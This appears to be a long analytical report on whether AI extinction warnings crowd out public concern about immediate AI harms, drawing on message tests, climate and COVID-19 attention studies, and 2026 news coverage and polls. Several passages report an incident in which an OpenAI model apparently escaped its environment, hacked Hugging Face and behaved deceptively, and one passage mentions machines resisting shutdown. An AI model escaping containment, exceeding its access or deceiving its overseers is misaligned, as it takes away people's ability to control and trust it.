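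Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a difficult case for their argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was about mass death. They reply that audiences in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many people still remembered bombed cities. This reply is reasonable, but it supports the third explanation and weakens the first. If people will face the deaths of millions when they can picture them, then the problem with AI extinction is that people can't picture it.

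People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which may explain why they reject detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress. This bias explains less about the MaxDiff test, in which people read short messages. A person can understand the claim that AI might kill everyone without knowing how fast computing power grows. The same bias should make people underestimate how quickly AI will take jobs, but job loss still ranked first in the test.

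The third explanation fits best, though not perfectly. Messages about children ranked second even among people without children. These people presumably weren't thinking of themselves, so concern for someone vulnerable may matter as much as personal experience. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

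A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. The paper cites surveys that found this, and the Zurich participants also rated it less likely than immediate harms. People might also believe the warning but not see how a petition would help, and the success of the hopeful article suggests that this matters. Neither explanation requires a special defence against thinking about death.

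The paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed low compared with searches for "AI suicide", which jumped after news of a Belgian man's death in 2023, Setzer's in 2024 and Raine's in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed very low until the news about Raine. Google's charts show each term relative to the highest point on the chart, so a line near the bottom may still represent many people. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and limited.

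The same charts show that searches for "AI extinction" rose again in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues connect with the burst of interest in AI suicide. If they are right, a story about an immediate harm led some people to look up extinction. The distraction hypothesis concerns the reverse effect, of extinction news on attention to other harms, but the two subjects apparently do not always compete.

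The four people who wrote the paper work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, all of which have an interest in persuading the public or shaping policy. They think the existential risk is real and want stronger rules to reduce it, so they are unlikely to have rigged a test against extinction messages. But they have a reason to favour a result that supports their strategy, which is to campaign on jobs and children and use the resulting laws against catastrophic risks too. Critics accuse people worried about extinction of doing roughly the opposite.

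### Concern that doesn't turn into action

Many people worry about AI, but few treat it as a priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

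Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue in advanced democracies. Among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, they found limited knowledge of AI and automation, widespread pessimism about their effects on jobs, and substantial demand for government action. A lack of public concern therefore does not explain why there is no major political fight over AI and jobs.

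One reason may be that people see losing a job as their own problem. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may also doubt that politicians would listen. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Someone who feels that way may worry a lot about AI and still see no point in writing to an MP.

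Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this the "mobilization gap". In a funding proposal on Manifund, it planned to give different groups texts about different AI harms and see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. The stated purpose was to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

A March 2026 trial with 3,467 British participants comes closest to directly comparing how well warnings about different AI harms get people to act. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

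The strongest theme scores exactly 100, so the index appears to measure the others against it. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. Suppose reading about environmental harm raised willingness to act by 0.35 points on some scale and reading about extinction raised it by 0.05. A proportional index would score them 100 and 14, and it would give the same scores if the increases were 3.5 and 0.5 points. The order of the themes is informative, but the index alone doesn't show whether the gap between them is large enough to matter.

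Signatures would be easier to interpret, although small differences between themes would be hard to detect. The Manifund proposal had eight groups. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 433 people. With a quarter of them signing, chance alone could easily produce a difference between two groups of:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 433) ≈ 0.058

That is nearly six percentage points. If 28% of the people who read about the environment signed and 24% of those who read about extinction did, the trial couldn't reliably detect the difference. A petition for AI regulation in general also has the same weakness as the Zurich petition, because people can sign it for any reason.

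The AI harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that research by Social Change Lab, possibly this same trial, had found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare. The network inferred that warfare was the most likely to cause protests, which doesn't follow, because environmental harm scored highest on the index of willingness to act. A person in Leeds who is horrified by autonomous drones may not know where to object to them, whereas a data centre needs planning permission from a council that holds public meetings.

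Messages about jobs came first in the American MaxDiff test but scored only 58 in Britain. The American test had no environmental messages, which were the strongest theme in Britain, so jobs were not compared with them. Job loss may also frighten people more in the United States, where workers have weaker legal protection. Extinction came last in both countries, and this agreement is more persuasive because the two studies used different methods.

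In a preregistered online experiment reported by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology. The effects were similar whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That might help explain the weakness of extinction warnings, since people have nobody obvious to be angry with today about an accident that might happen in ten years. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed outrage got more likes and reposts, which brought their petitions more signatures. But among posts that spread equally far, outrage was associated with fewer signatures.

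These findings are compatible because the trial measured how angry readers felt, while the analysis of X measured how angry the posts sounded. People may also share an angry post instead of doing anything else. So the AI warnings people see most often on social media may not be the ones that lead them to act.

Comparisons outside surveys are harder to make fairly. PauseAI, a group that campaigns mainly on extinction, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. But signing a petition takes much less time than going to a protest, and the people in Pennsylvania had a specific project to stop and a good chance of stopping it.

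### From present problems to future ones

Campaigners can combine several themes in one message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to recent warning signs and possible catastrophes, and ending with what the government should do.

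In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

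This counts against the mortality explanation, because the second message was at least as frightening as the first. The second message added evidence, whereas the first, like the warnings of 2023, relied heavily on the authority of the people behind it.

The incident is also hard to place on either side of the distraction debate. The hacking was an immediate harm, but it was also an example of a machine escaping human control. A reporter who covers such an incident gives space to both present harm and existential risk, so neither subject has to take space from the other.

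Focus groups are small, and these can't show that the order of the message matters. Engagious had decided before the research that current problems should come first, and it does not report a comparison with groups that heard about catastrophe first. The groups also can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, because the second script differed in other ways. It included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and a claim that AI is dehumanizing replaced one that it makes people dumber. Different people may also have taken part.

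Participants in the first round supported six policy measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to the general idea of "more regulation", which may partly explain why the Republicans in Roniger's study saw so much risk but wanted less regulation. If people will support the rules anyway, talk of extinction may add little to the demand for them, and the spillover described earlier would be small.

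### What a weak message can displace

The distraction hypothesis depends on extinction warnings strongly influencing the public. If they move few people to act, they probably draw few people away from other causes. Somebody who would have joined a campaign against biased hiring software is unlikely to drop it because of a message that ranked last of six. On this evidence, concerns about immediate harms, such as those involving jobs, children and data centres, are more likely to compete with one another for the public's energy than with warnings of extinction.

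This argument holds for ordinary people's willingness to act, although MaxDiff and the British index measure only relative strength. It does not hold for news space, because an extinction story takes up space whether or not readers respond to it. If that story replaces one about data centres, readers see the warning least likely to make them act instead of the one most likely to. The weaker the extinction message is, the more this replacement hurts campaigns on immediate harms.

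Surveys of ordinary adults may not predict how institutions respond to warnings, because a message that fails with the public can still persuade a few influential people. With a staff of three, ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. A warning that does not move most voters could therefore still take up legislators' limited time.

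## What repeated coverage does, and the case of climate and COVID-19

The Zurich experiments used five headlines, but the effect of months of coverage on readers depends on how quickly the effect of a story fades and how much each new story adds. The most useful evidence comes from experiments on political news and from the COVID-19 pandemic, which dominated the news in 2020 while climate change received less attention.

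### How long the effect of a frame lasts

Most framing research has relied on one-off tests too. Lecheler and Keer note that some scholars have criticised it for this, because framing in real life builds up over time. More researchers now question their participants again after a delay. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), by Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese, reviewed these longer studies and reported that most of them found effects that outlasted the first exposure. In an earlier experiment, Lecheler and de Vreese had measured opinions again after one day, one week and two weeks. The effect was surprisingly durable, and persisted most among people with moderate political knowledge.

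Two weeks is short compared with a year of news. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), which covers research in the leading communication journals, found few studies that focused on long-term influence. Lecheler and de Vreese add that researchers know little about how long framing affects behaviour or emotions, which is a serious gap here because worry is an emotion.

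A simple model shows why durability matters so much. Suppose a week of headlines moves a reader's rating by *a* points, and a fraction *r* of any existing effect survives until the following week. If the coverage continues, the total effect settles at:

a / (1 − r)

The largest Zurich study could not rule out a fall of about 0.18 points, on a ten-point scale, in how serious people thought immediate harms were. If half of the effect lasted from each week to the next, steady coverage could increase that fall to 0.36 points. If 80% lasted, the fall could reach 0.9 points, which would be hard to dismiss. Steady coverage would increase any spillover in the same way.

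In the model, the tenth week of headlines affects people as much as the first, which is doubtful. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* compared the language of news articles with that of the tweets sharing them. Articles with more anxious language tended to be shared in more anxious tweets, but the odds of an anxious tweet were nearly 60% lower once the American death toll had reached the upper half of its range. People seem to have got used to frightening news even as the situation got worse. However, a death toll only rises, so the data can't separate its effect from that of time passing. If people get used to extinction warnings in the same way, later warnings will add less worry about extinction and probably distract people less from other AI harms.

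Competing frames also shorten the effect, and Lecheler and de Vreese found that its durability depends heavily on whether people encounter them. In experiments published in 2010, the American political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. People who had thought hard about the first message were the exception. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman likewise found that people who form strong opinions early tend to defend them against later challenges.

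In 2023 critics replied to the extinction statement within days, so many readers must have seen both sides, whereas each Zurich group read only one kind of headline. Most people know little about AI and probably hold their opinions about it weakly, so a deepfake scandal could undo the effect of an extinction warning a month earlier. Extinction risk would have to dominate the news for a long time to cause lasting distraction, and the count across 27 countries shows no sign that it did.

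### The finite pool of worry

Framing experiments mostly compare competing views of one issue, but the distraction hypothesis is about two different dangers. The main psychological theory about how such worries interact is the finite pool of worry, which holds that a new worry pushes out an old one. It draws on work by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who suggested in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. These resources recover with time, so people prefer not to face two losses on the same day. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea in 1997 to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

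Early evidence supported her. Weber and the environmental psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh both found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this shift by doubting that the problem was real or serious. The pandemic allowed a stricter test because it arrived suddenly, frightened nearly everybody, and had nothing to do with how people already felt about the climate.

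Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known British test, reported in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was, and the answers to three did not change detectably. Ratings on the fourth, about how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Acceptance that climate change is real and caused by humans rose slightly.

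The researchers also made people choose between the two threats, which the Zurich ratings did not:

| Bigger threat to the future of | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

Over the same period, people in Britain tweeted about the climate much less. In a collection of about 124 million tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

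The survey answers are reassuring about belief but less so about worry. A woman whose father is in hospital with COVID-19 may worry less about melting glaciers while still believing that they are melting. The only answer that fell was the most personal one, where a limit on worry would be most likely to show. Evensen and colleagues suggest that future studies measure emotion more directly. A third of the people they questioned in 2019 also did not answer the second survey, and these people may have cared less about the subject.

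Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys. They might have raised concern before the pandemic lowered it again, leaving no change overall. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because few participants had joined the protests, and the views of those who had heard about these events changed no differently from the views of those who had not.

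An experiment by Berazneva and colleagues, cited in *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), avoids that difficulty. The researchers told young American adults about the pandemic's actual effects on health and the economy in their states, and this information did not crowd out their environmental concerns. The experiment is the closest parallel to the Zurich design, and its result was much the same.

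### Fewer posts, and calmer ones

The strongest evidence for the finite pool of worry comes from social media. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied nearly 19 million tweets that mentioned climate change. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the number of these tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. The decline continued in 2021 even though Twitter had gained users and news coverage of the climate had increased.

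Smirnov and Hsieh also compared individual days, controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. According to Dunaief's newspaper column *D. None of the Above*, they estimated that every thousand new American cases was associated with about 40 fewer climate tweets a day, and every thousand new deaths with 3,308 fewer. The drop for deaths is roughly 15% of the 2019 average of about 22,000 climate tweets a day.

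The fall was steeper on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that American users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. Disasters could evidently bring some attention back to climate change even during the pandemic.

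These are all measures of attention, although Stony Brook's headline refers to "concern". On worry, Smirnov and Hsieh found that climate tweets contained less fear and anger when COVID-19 was at its worst. A larger study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three word lists to detect emotion. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

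The average tweet about the climate can become calmer without anyone becoming less worried, because the mix of people tweeting about it can change. Suppose that ten activists post furious messages about the climate every week and ten scientists post dry ones. If the activists spend a month posting about hospitals instead, the average climate tweet becomes much calmer. To rule this out, a researcher would have to follow the same accounts over time. Even then, the tweets would show only what people chose to express in public, at a time when complaining about the climate may have seemed tactless.

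The daily link between climate tweets and COVID-19 weakened after 2020, but there were fewer climate tweets in 2021 than in 2020, so attention to climate did not return. The weaker link may therefore not mean that displacement wears off as a new threat becomes familiar. Once people stop discussing a subject, it may take a new event to bring it back.

### Measuring worry and attention together

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) treat the theory as two claims: that people have a limited amount of worry, and that people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to others. They call the second the finite pool of attention. The team, which included Weber, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

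Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) had described the data on a conference poster. They collected about 15,000 survey responses in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative sample of Americans in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. For the six cities, their analysis took roughly this form:

answer = b × log(daily cases) + d × day + personal characteristics + city

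Here b measures how answers changed with the number of COVID-19 cases, and d measures any steady change over the months. The supplement to an early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, gives the values of b. The values in brackets could be due to chance.

| Subject | Worried about it | Thought about it | Discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
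| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | (−0.004) |
| Terrorism | (+0.001) | −0.02 | (−0.01) |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a hundredfold rise in cases multiplies these figures by about 4.6. It would raise worry about the economy by 0.28 points, raise worry about climate change by 0.05 and reduce thinking about climate change by 0.05. The last two effects are tiny, but they have opposite signs, as Sisco and colleagues' distinction predicts. Similarly, on Twitter and in the news, more attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism and more to the economy and unemployment.

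However, the value of d complicates the conclusion that worry about climate change did not fall. Worry fell by about 0.001 points a day regardless of the number of cases. Allowing for rounding, that is a fall of 0.1 to 0.4 points over the nine months, more than the rise associated with a hundredfold increase in cases. Slow displacement by the pandemic would produce such a decline, but so would many other things. Worry about terrorism fell at a similar rate.

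In the American sample, a person who was one point more worried about COVID-19 was on average half a point more worried about climate change, after allowing for politics, age and education. People who were more worried about COVID-19 were not noticeably more worried about illegal immigration, which suggests that the link isn't just due to nervous people worrying about everything. Sisco and colleagues also report that when the same person grew more worried about the pandemic, their worry about the climate tended to rise too, which a nervous temperament can't explain. They concluded that "worry begets worry", an effect psychologists call affect generalization, in which a feeling about one danger spreads to others. Some people saw the pandemic and climate change as related, but this only partly explained the connection.

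The surveys, tweets, Facebook links and news articles all show that attention to climate change fell. The surveys are better evidence about worry than the tweets, because the researchers asked people directly and included those who never post. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed and cites research that found climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

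The psychologist Leaf Van Boven told the University of Colorado Boulder (2020) that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, "even momentarily", can make it seem more frightening, and that a risk seems less dangerous when their attention is elsewhere. If he is right, a long loss of attention may eventually reduce worry. Evensen and colleagues stopped measuring in June 2020 and Sisco and colleagues in August, perhaps too early to detect such a decline.

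### From the pandemic to AI

In the climate studies, an immediate threat took attention from a distant one, whereas the distraction hypothesis is that a distant threat takes attention from immediate ones. Smirnov suggested to Dunaief that people put their energy into the most immediate threat, and Van Boven thinks people discount dangers that seem far off or abstract. On that reasoning, a cloned-voice scam should draw attention away from extinction risk. Critics of extinction talk therefore need a different mechanism, such as Meredith Whittaker's suggestion that the extinction story is more exciting than the problems regulators have to solve.

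COVID-19 also competed for attention far more strongly than extinction warnings have. It closed schools and killed people's relatives, whereas someone who skips the news may never hear that AI might end humanity. If lockdown barely changed what people in Britain believed about the climate, a few months of extinction warnings seem unlikely to change beliefs about deepfakes much.

People's views about AI are less settled than their views about the climate, which weakens that argument. Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020. In 2008, when the subject was less familiar, a recession displaced it. Most people first thought seriously about AI's dangers after ChatGPT appeared, so their worries about AI in 2023 may have been more like worries about the climate in 2008.

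The biggest difference is that climate change and COVID-19 are separate problems, while extinction risk and the immediate harms of AI come from the same technology and often the same companies. This could make spillover more likely. The economy and jobs were the subjects most obviously tied to the pandemic, and people worried, thought and talked about them more as cases rose. If AI works the same way, months of heavy extinction coverage should raise worry about immediate harms and attention to them. As with the recession in Zhu's study, the rise should be largest for harms that reporters connect with the warnings. If worry spreads through emotion alone, it should rise even for harms the coverage never mentions.

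A shared cause could instead make crowding out more likely, because people may treat extinction and bias as competing answers to the question of what is wrong with AI. Conlon, an economist, tested something similar by giving people information about one attribute of an option they were judging. The information increased that attribute's influence on their judgements by 69% and reduced the influence of the other attributes by 10%. The effect was about as large among people who already knew the information, so it came mainly from redirecting attention.

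If news about AI works like this, extinction coverage should increase concern about AI as a whole while making people less likely to mention bias or fraud when pollsters ask what worries them about it. The drop in mentions might be hard to detect. Suppose 30% of people normally name bias, and the coverage reduces that to 27%. Two polls of 1,000 people each could not reliably detect the change, because chance alone can produce a gap of four points.

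Sisco and colleagues' distinction leads to a third prediction, that attention will shift while worry stays the same. During a burst of extinction warnings, people would post and talk less about biased software and newspapers would cover it less, but survey ratings of its seriousness would stay level. A poll taken that month would therefore seem to be evidence against distraction, even though attention had shifted. If Van Boven is right about attention, the ratings would start to fall only later, and only if the burst lasted.

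## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the polls around them

The second wave of warnings began on the evening of 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

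Similar resignations had happened before, and this one might have passed quickly if Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, had not publicly agreed with it. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that day, wrote that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and that most people could then die. Within days the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

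Hopkins (2026) notes in his newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that the Wall Street Journal had the story within hours. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian followed. Coxon appeared on Anderson Cooper's CNN programme, as pictured in Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), and later on PBS and Fox News. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

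Hopkins reported that the post had 104 million views after one day, and Axios put the figure above 110 million. A view only means that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several. Because the figures cover a single post, they can't be used to work out how many articles or minutes of airtime went to extinction risk that month, or what editors dropped to make room. With midterm elections approaching and a war in Iran, editors may have dropped stories unrelated to AI.

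Some of the coverage also dealt with other dangers. Axios listed biological weapons and cyberattacks by people alongside machines that resist being switched off, and noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. A second Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), has an alarming title but quotes Hinton saying that anybody who gives a probability of extinction is "just making a wild guess". It also cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

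### What the critics objected to

Gary Marcus addressed his complaint to Anderson Cooper, and other critics also blamed interviewers at least as much as their guests. Ball thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he was disturbed by the lack of follow-up questions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI model that had hacked Hugging Face, and nobody asked how such a hack would lead to extinction. Nor did anyone seem curious about where Hubinger's 10% came from. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best.

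Ball listed the neglected dangers as fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He cited Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that existential claims may create a smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anybody intends it. Critics made the same charge in 2023. Ball's newer complaint was about how the hacking episode was reported. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed poor security at OpenAI, whose engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

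A count of stories by subject would miss this kind of distraction, because the heavy coverage of the hacking would add to the total for immediate harms. If Ball is right, though, the coverage led readers to fear the AI when they should have been asking why its owner had failed to prevent the hacking. In Entman's terms, the frame changed who was to blame. It may also have changed the remedy, since a pause seems a more fitting response to a rogue machine than the inspections and penalties that would suit a negligent company.

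Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the press, went further in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), accusing reporters of telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everybody. He said the panic distracted people from "less fantastical horrors", chiefly the dismantling of American regulators, and let outlets chase clicks without challenging the powerful. He also complained that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. But Coxon had warned about self-improving systems, which don't need to be conscious, so Bode was answering a cruder claim than the one that started the story. The distraction he described also differs from the one this report examines, because corruption in Washington is not an AI harm. Evidence that extinction news doesn't reduce worry about deepfakes would therefore not refute his claim.

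Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was the calmest of the critics. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but added that a thousand other things were "already going to happen". He began with jobs, and wanted policies that would encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He thought that if the panic focused on death, people wouldn't be able to talk about anything else. The interview also covered schools, health care and what managers do with AI, so Axios was by then giving space to some of the neglected subjects. But on 2 November, eight weeks after Coxon's post, the interview's first question was still about extinction.

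### Those who welcomed the warnings

Hopkins welcomed the alarm and thought the danger might prove easier to fix than the Cold War. The commentator Andrew Doyle worried that a public tired of climate activists would dismiss the researchers as doom-mongers. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, told Newsnight that a person would have to be a "moron" to ignore such warnings from the experts themselves.

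None of these replies answers the charge of distraction, because a warning can be true and worth broadcasting and still push a story about wage theft off the front page. Senator Chris Van Hollen came closer to an answer, apparently without intending to. He wanted the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules to stop AI "from doing grave harm", with compulsory safeguards and testing, and grave harm covers more than extinction. The article that quoted him, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), combined the fear of extinction and the industry's alleged corruption in one headline. Bode thought talk of extinction was hiding the corruption, but at least one left-wing outlet used it to draw readers to that subject.

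### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pollsters soon asked Americans about the extinction warnings, and several reported rising alarm. But pollsters can show a change only if they ask the same question in the same words before and after the warnings. Few of the published figures meet that standard. This table lists those that do.

| Question | Earlier answers | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (more harm) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
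| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? (liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| The same question (conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

The first row is the more useful for the distraction hypothesis, because it concerns everyday harm and has a reading less than six months before Coxon's post. It comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, whose pollsters describe the result as little changed since March. If extinction coverage had made people forget the ordinary harms of AI, the share expecting more harm than good should have dropped. If it had made them suspicious of AI in general, the share should have risen. It fell by two points, which could easily be chance. With 1,500 people in each poll, for example, the uncertainty would be roughly:

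−2 ± 1.96 × √(55 × 45 / 1,500 + 53 × 47 / 1,500) ≈ −2 ± 3.6 points

So the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly six points to a rise of nearly two. That range rules out both a collapse in worry about daily life and a large spillover, but it is consistent with a modest decline. The question also asks people to weigh all of AI's harms against all its benefits, so someone who stopped thinking about deepfakes and started thinking about extinction might give the same answer both times.

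The April 2025 reading makes the result harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported an 11-point rise between then and March 2026, or about a point a month. Had that continued, the figure would have reached about 61% by the end of September, eight points above the actual reading. Three readings are too few to show whether the warnings caused that gap by drawing attention away from other harms or whether the rise would have slowed anyway. Opinion seldom moves in a straight line for long, and the people easiest to convince may already have been convinced by March.

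Other concerns had also been rising well before the warnings. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Polls would probably have shown more worry about AI in October 2026 than in the previous autumn even if Coxon had kept his job.

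### Worry about the end of the human race

The other rows of the table come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals became much more worried between 2023 and September 2026, and conservatives did not. Extinction coverage reached both groups, and Coxon went on Fox News to praise President Trump as a dealmaker. If hearing the warnings were enough to raise worry, conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have discounted the warnings because Trump dismissed them, or they may have heard less about them.

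The divergence may also have started earlier. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest (56% to 45%), and attitudes had shifted along party lines by August 2026. The three years between the two readings also included a change of president, several generations of AI models and much argument about data centres, all of which could also have affected attitudes.

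YouGov's earlier surveys partly fill that gap for the public as a whole. In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That November, after the extinction statement and a summer of articles about it, YouGov (2023) found 43%. The figure was 36% in a late 2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and 43% in YouGov's June 2025 survey.

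These figures are a problem for both sides of the dispute. The best-known warning about extinction from AI came between the first two surveys, and worry about extinction did not visibly rise. If the statement didn't increase that worry, it is hard to see how it could have displaced others. The surveys may have started too late to show the effect, since the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in Time came out before the first one in April. The April survey also asked about eight other ways humanity might end, including nuclear war and an alien invasion, which could have affected people's answers about AI.

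The series also shows roughly how much the figure moves on its own. Between November 2023 and June 2025, it fell by seven points and then rose by seven, without a wave of warnings on the scale of 2023 or 2026. The 19-point rise among liberals is much larger, though results for a subgroup vary more than results for the full sample. A rise of five or six points in the whole public is smaller than those earlier swings, so I would hesitate to attribute it to the news.

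### Polls that only look comparable

Journalists had larger poll numbers to choose from. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September. Of these, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. A year earlier, 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The two polls used different answer options, so the ten-point difference doesn't establish that fear of extinction rose.

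The two polls measured different beliefs, and the table shows how much the answer depends on the question. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well call that a moderate risk, but could not consistently call extinction likely.

| When | What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | They are concerned that it will end the human race | 43% |
| October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
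| May–June 2026 | It is likely to cause extinction (voters only) | About 25% |
| Mid-September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | They are concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

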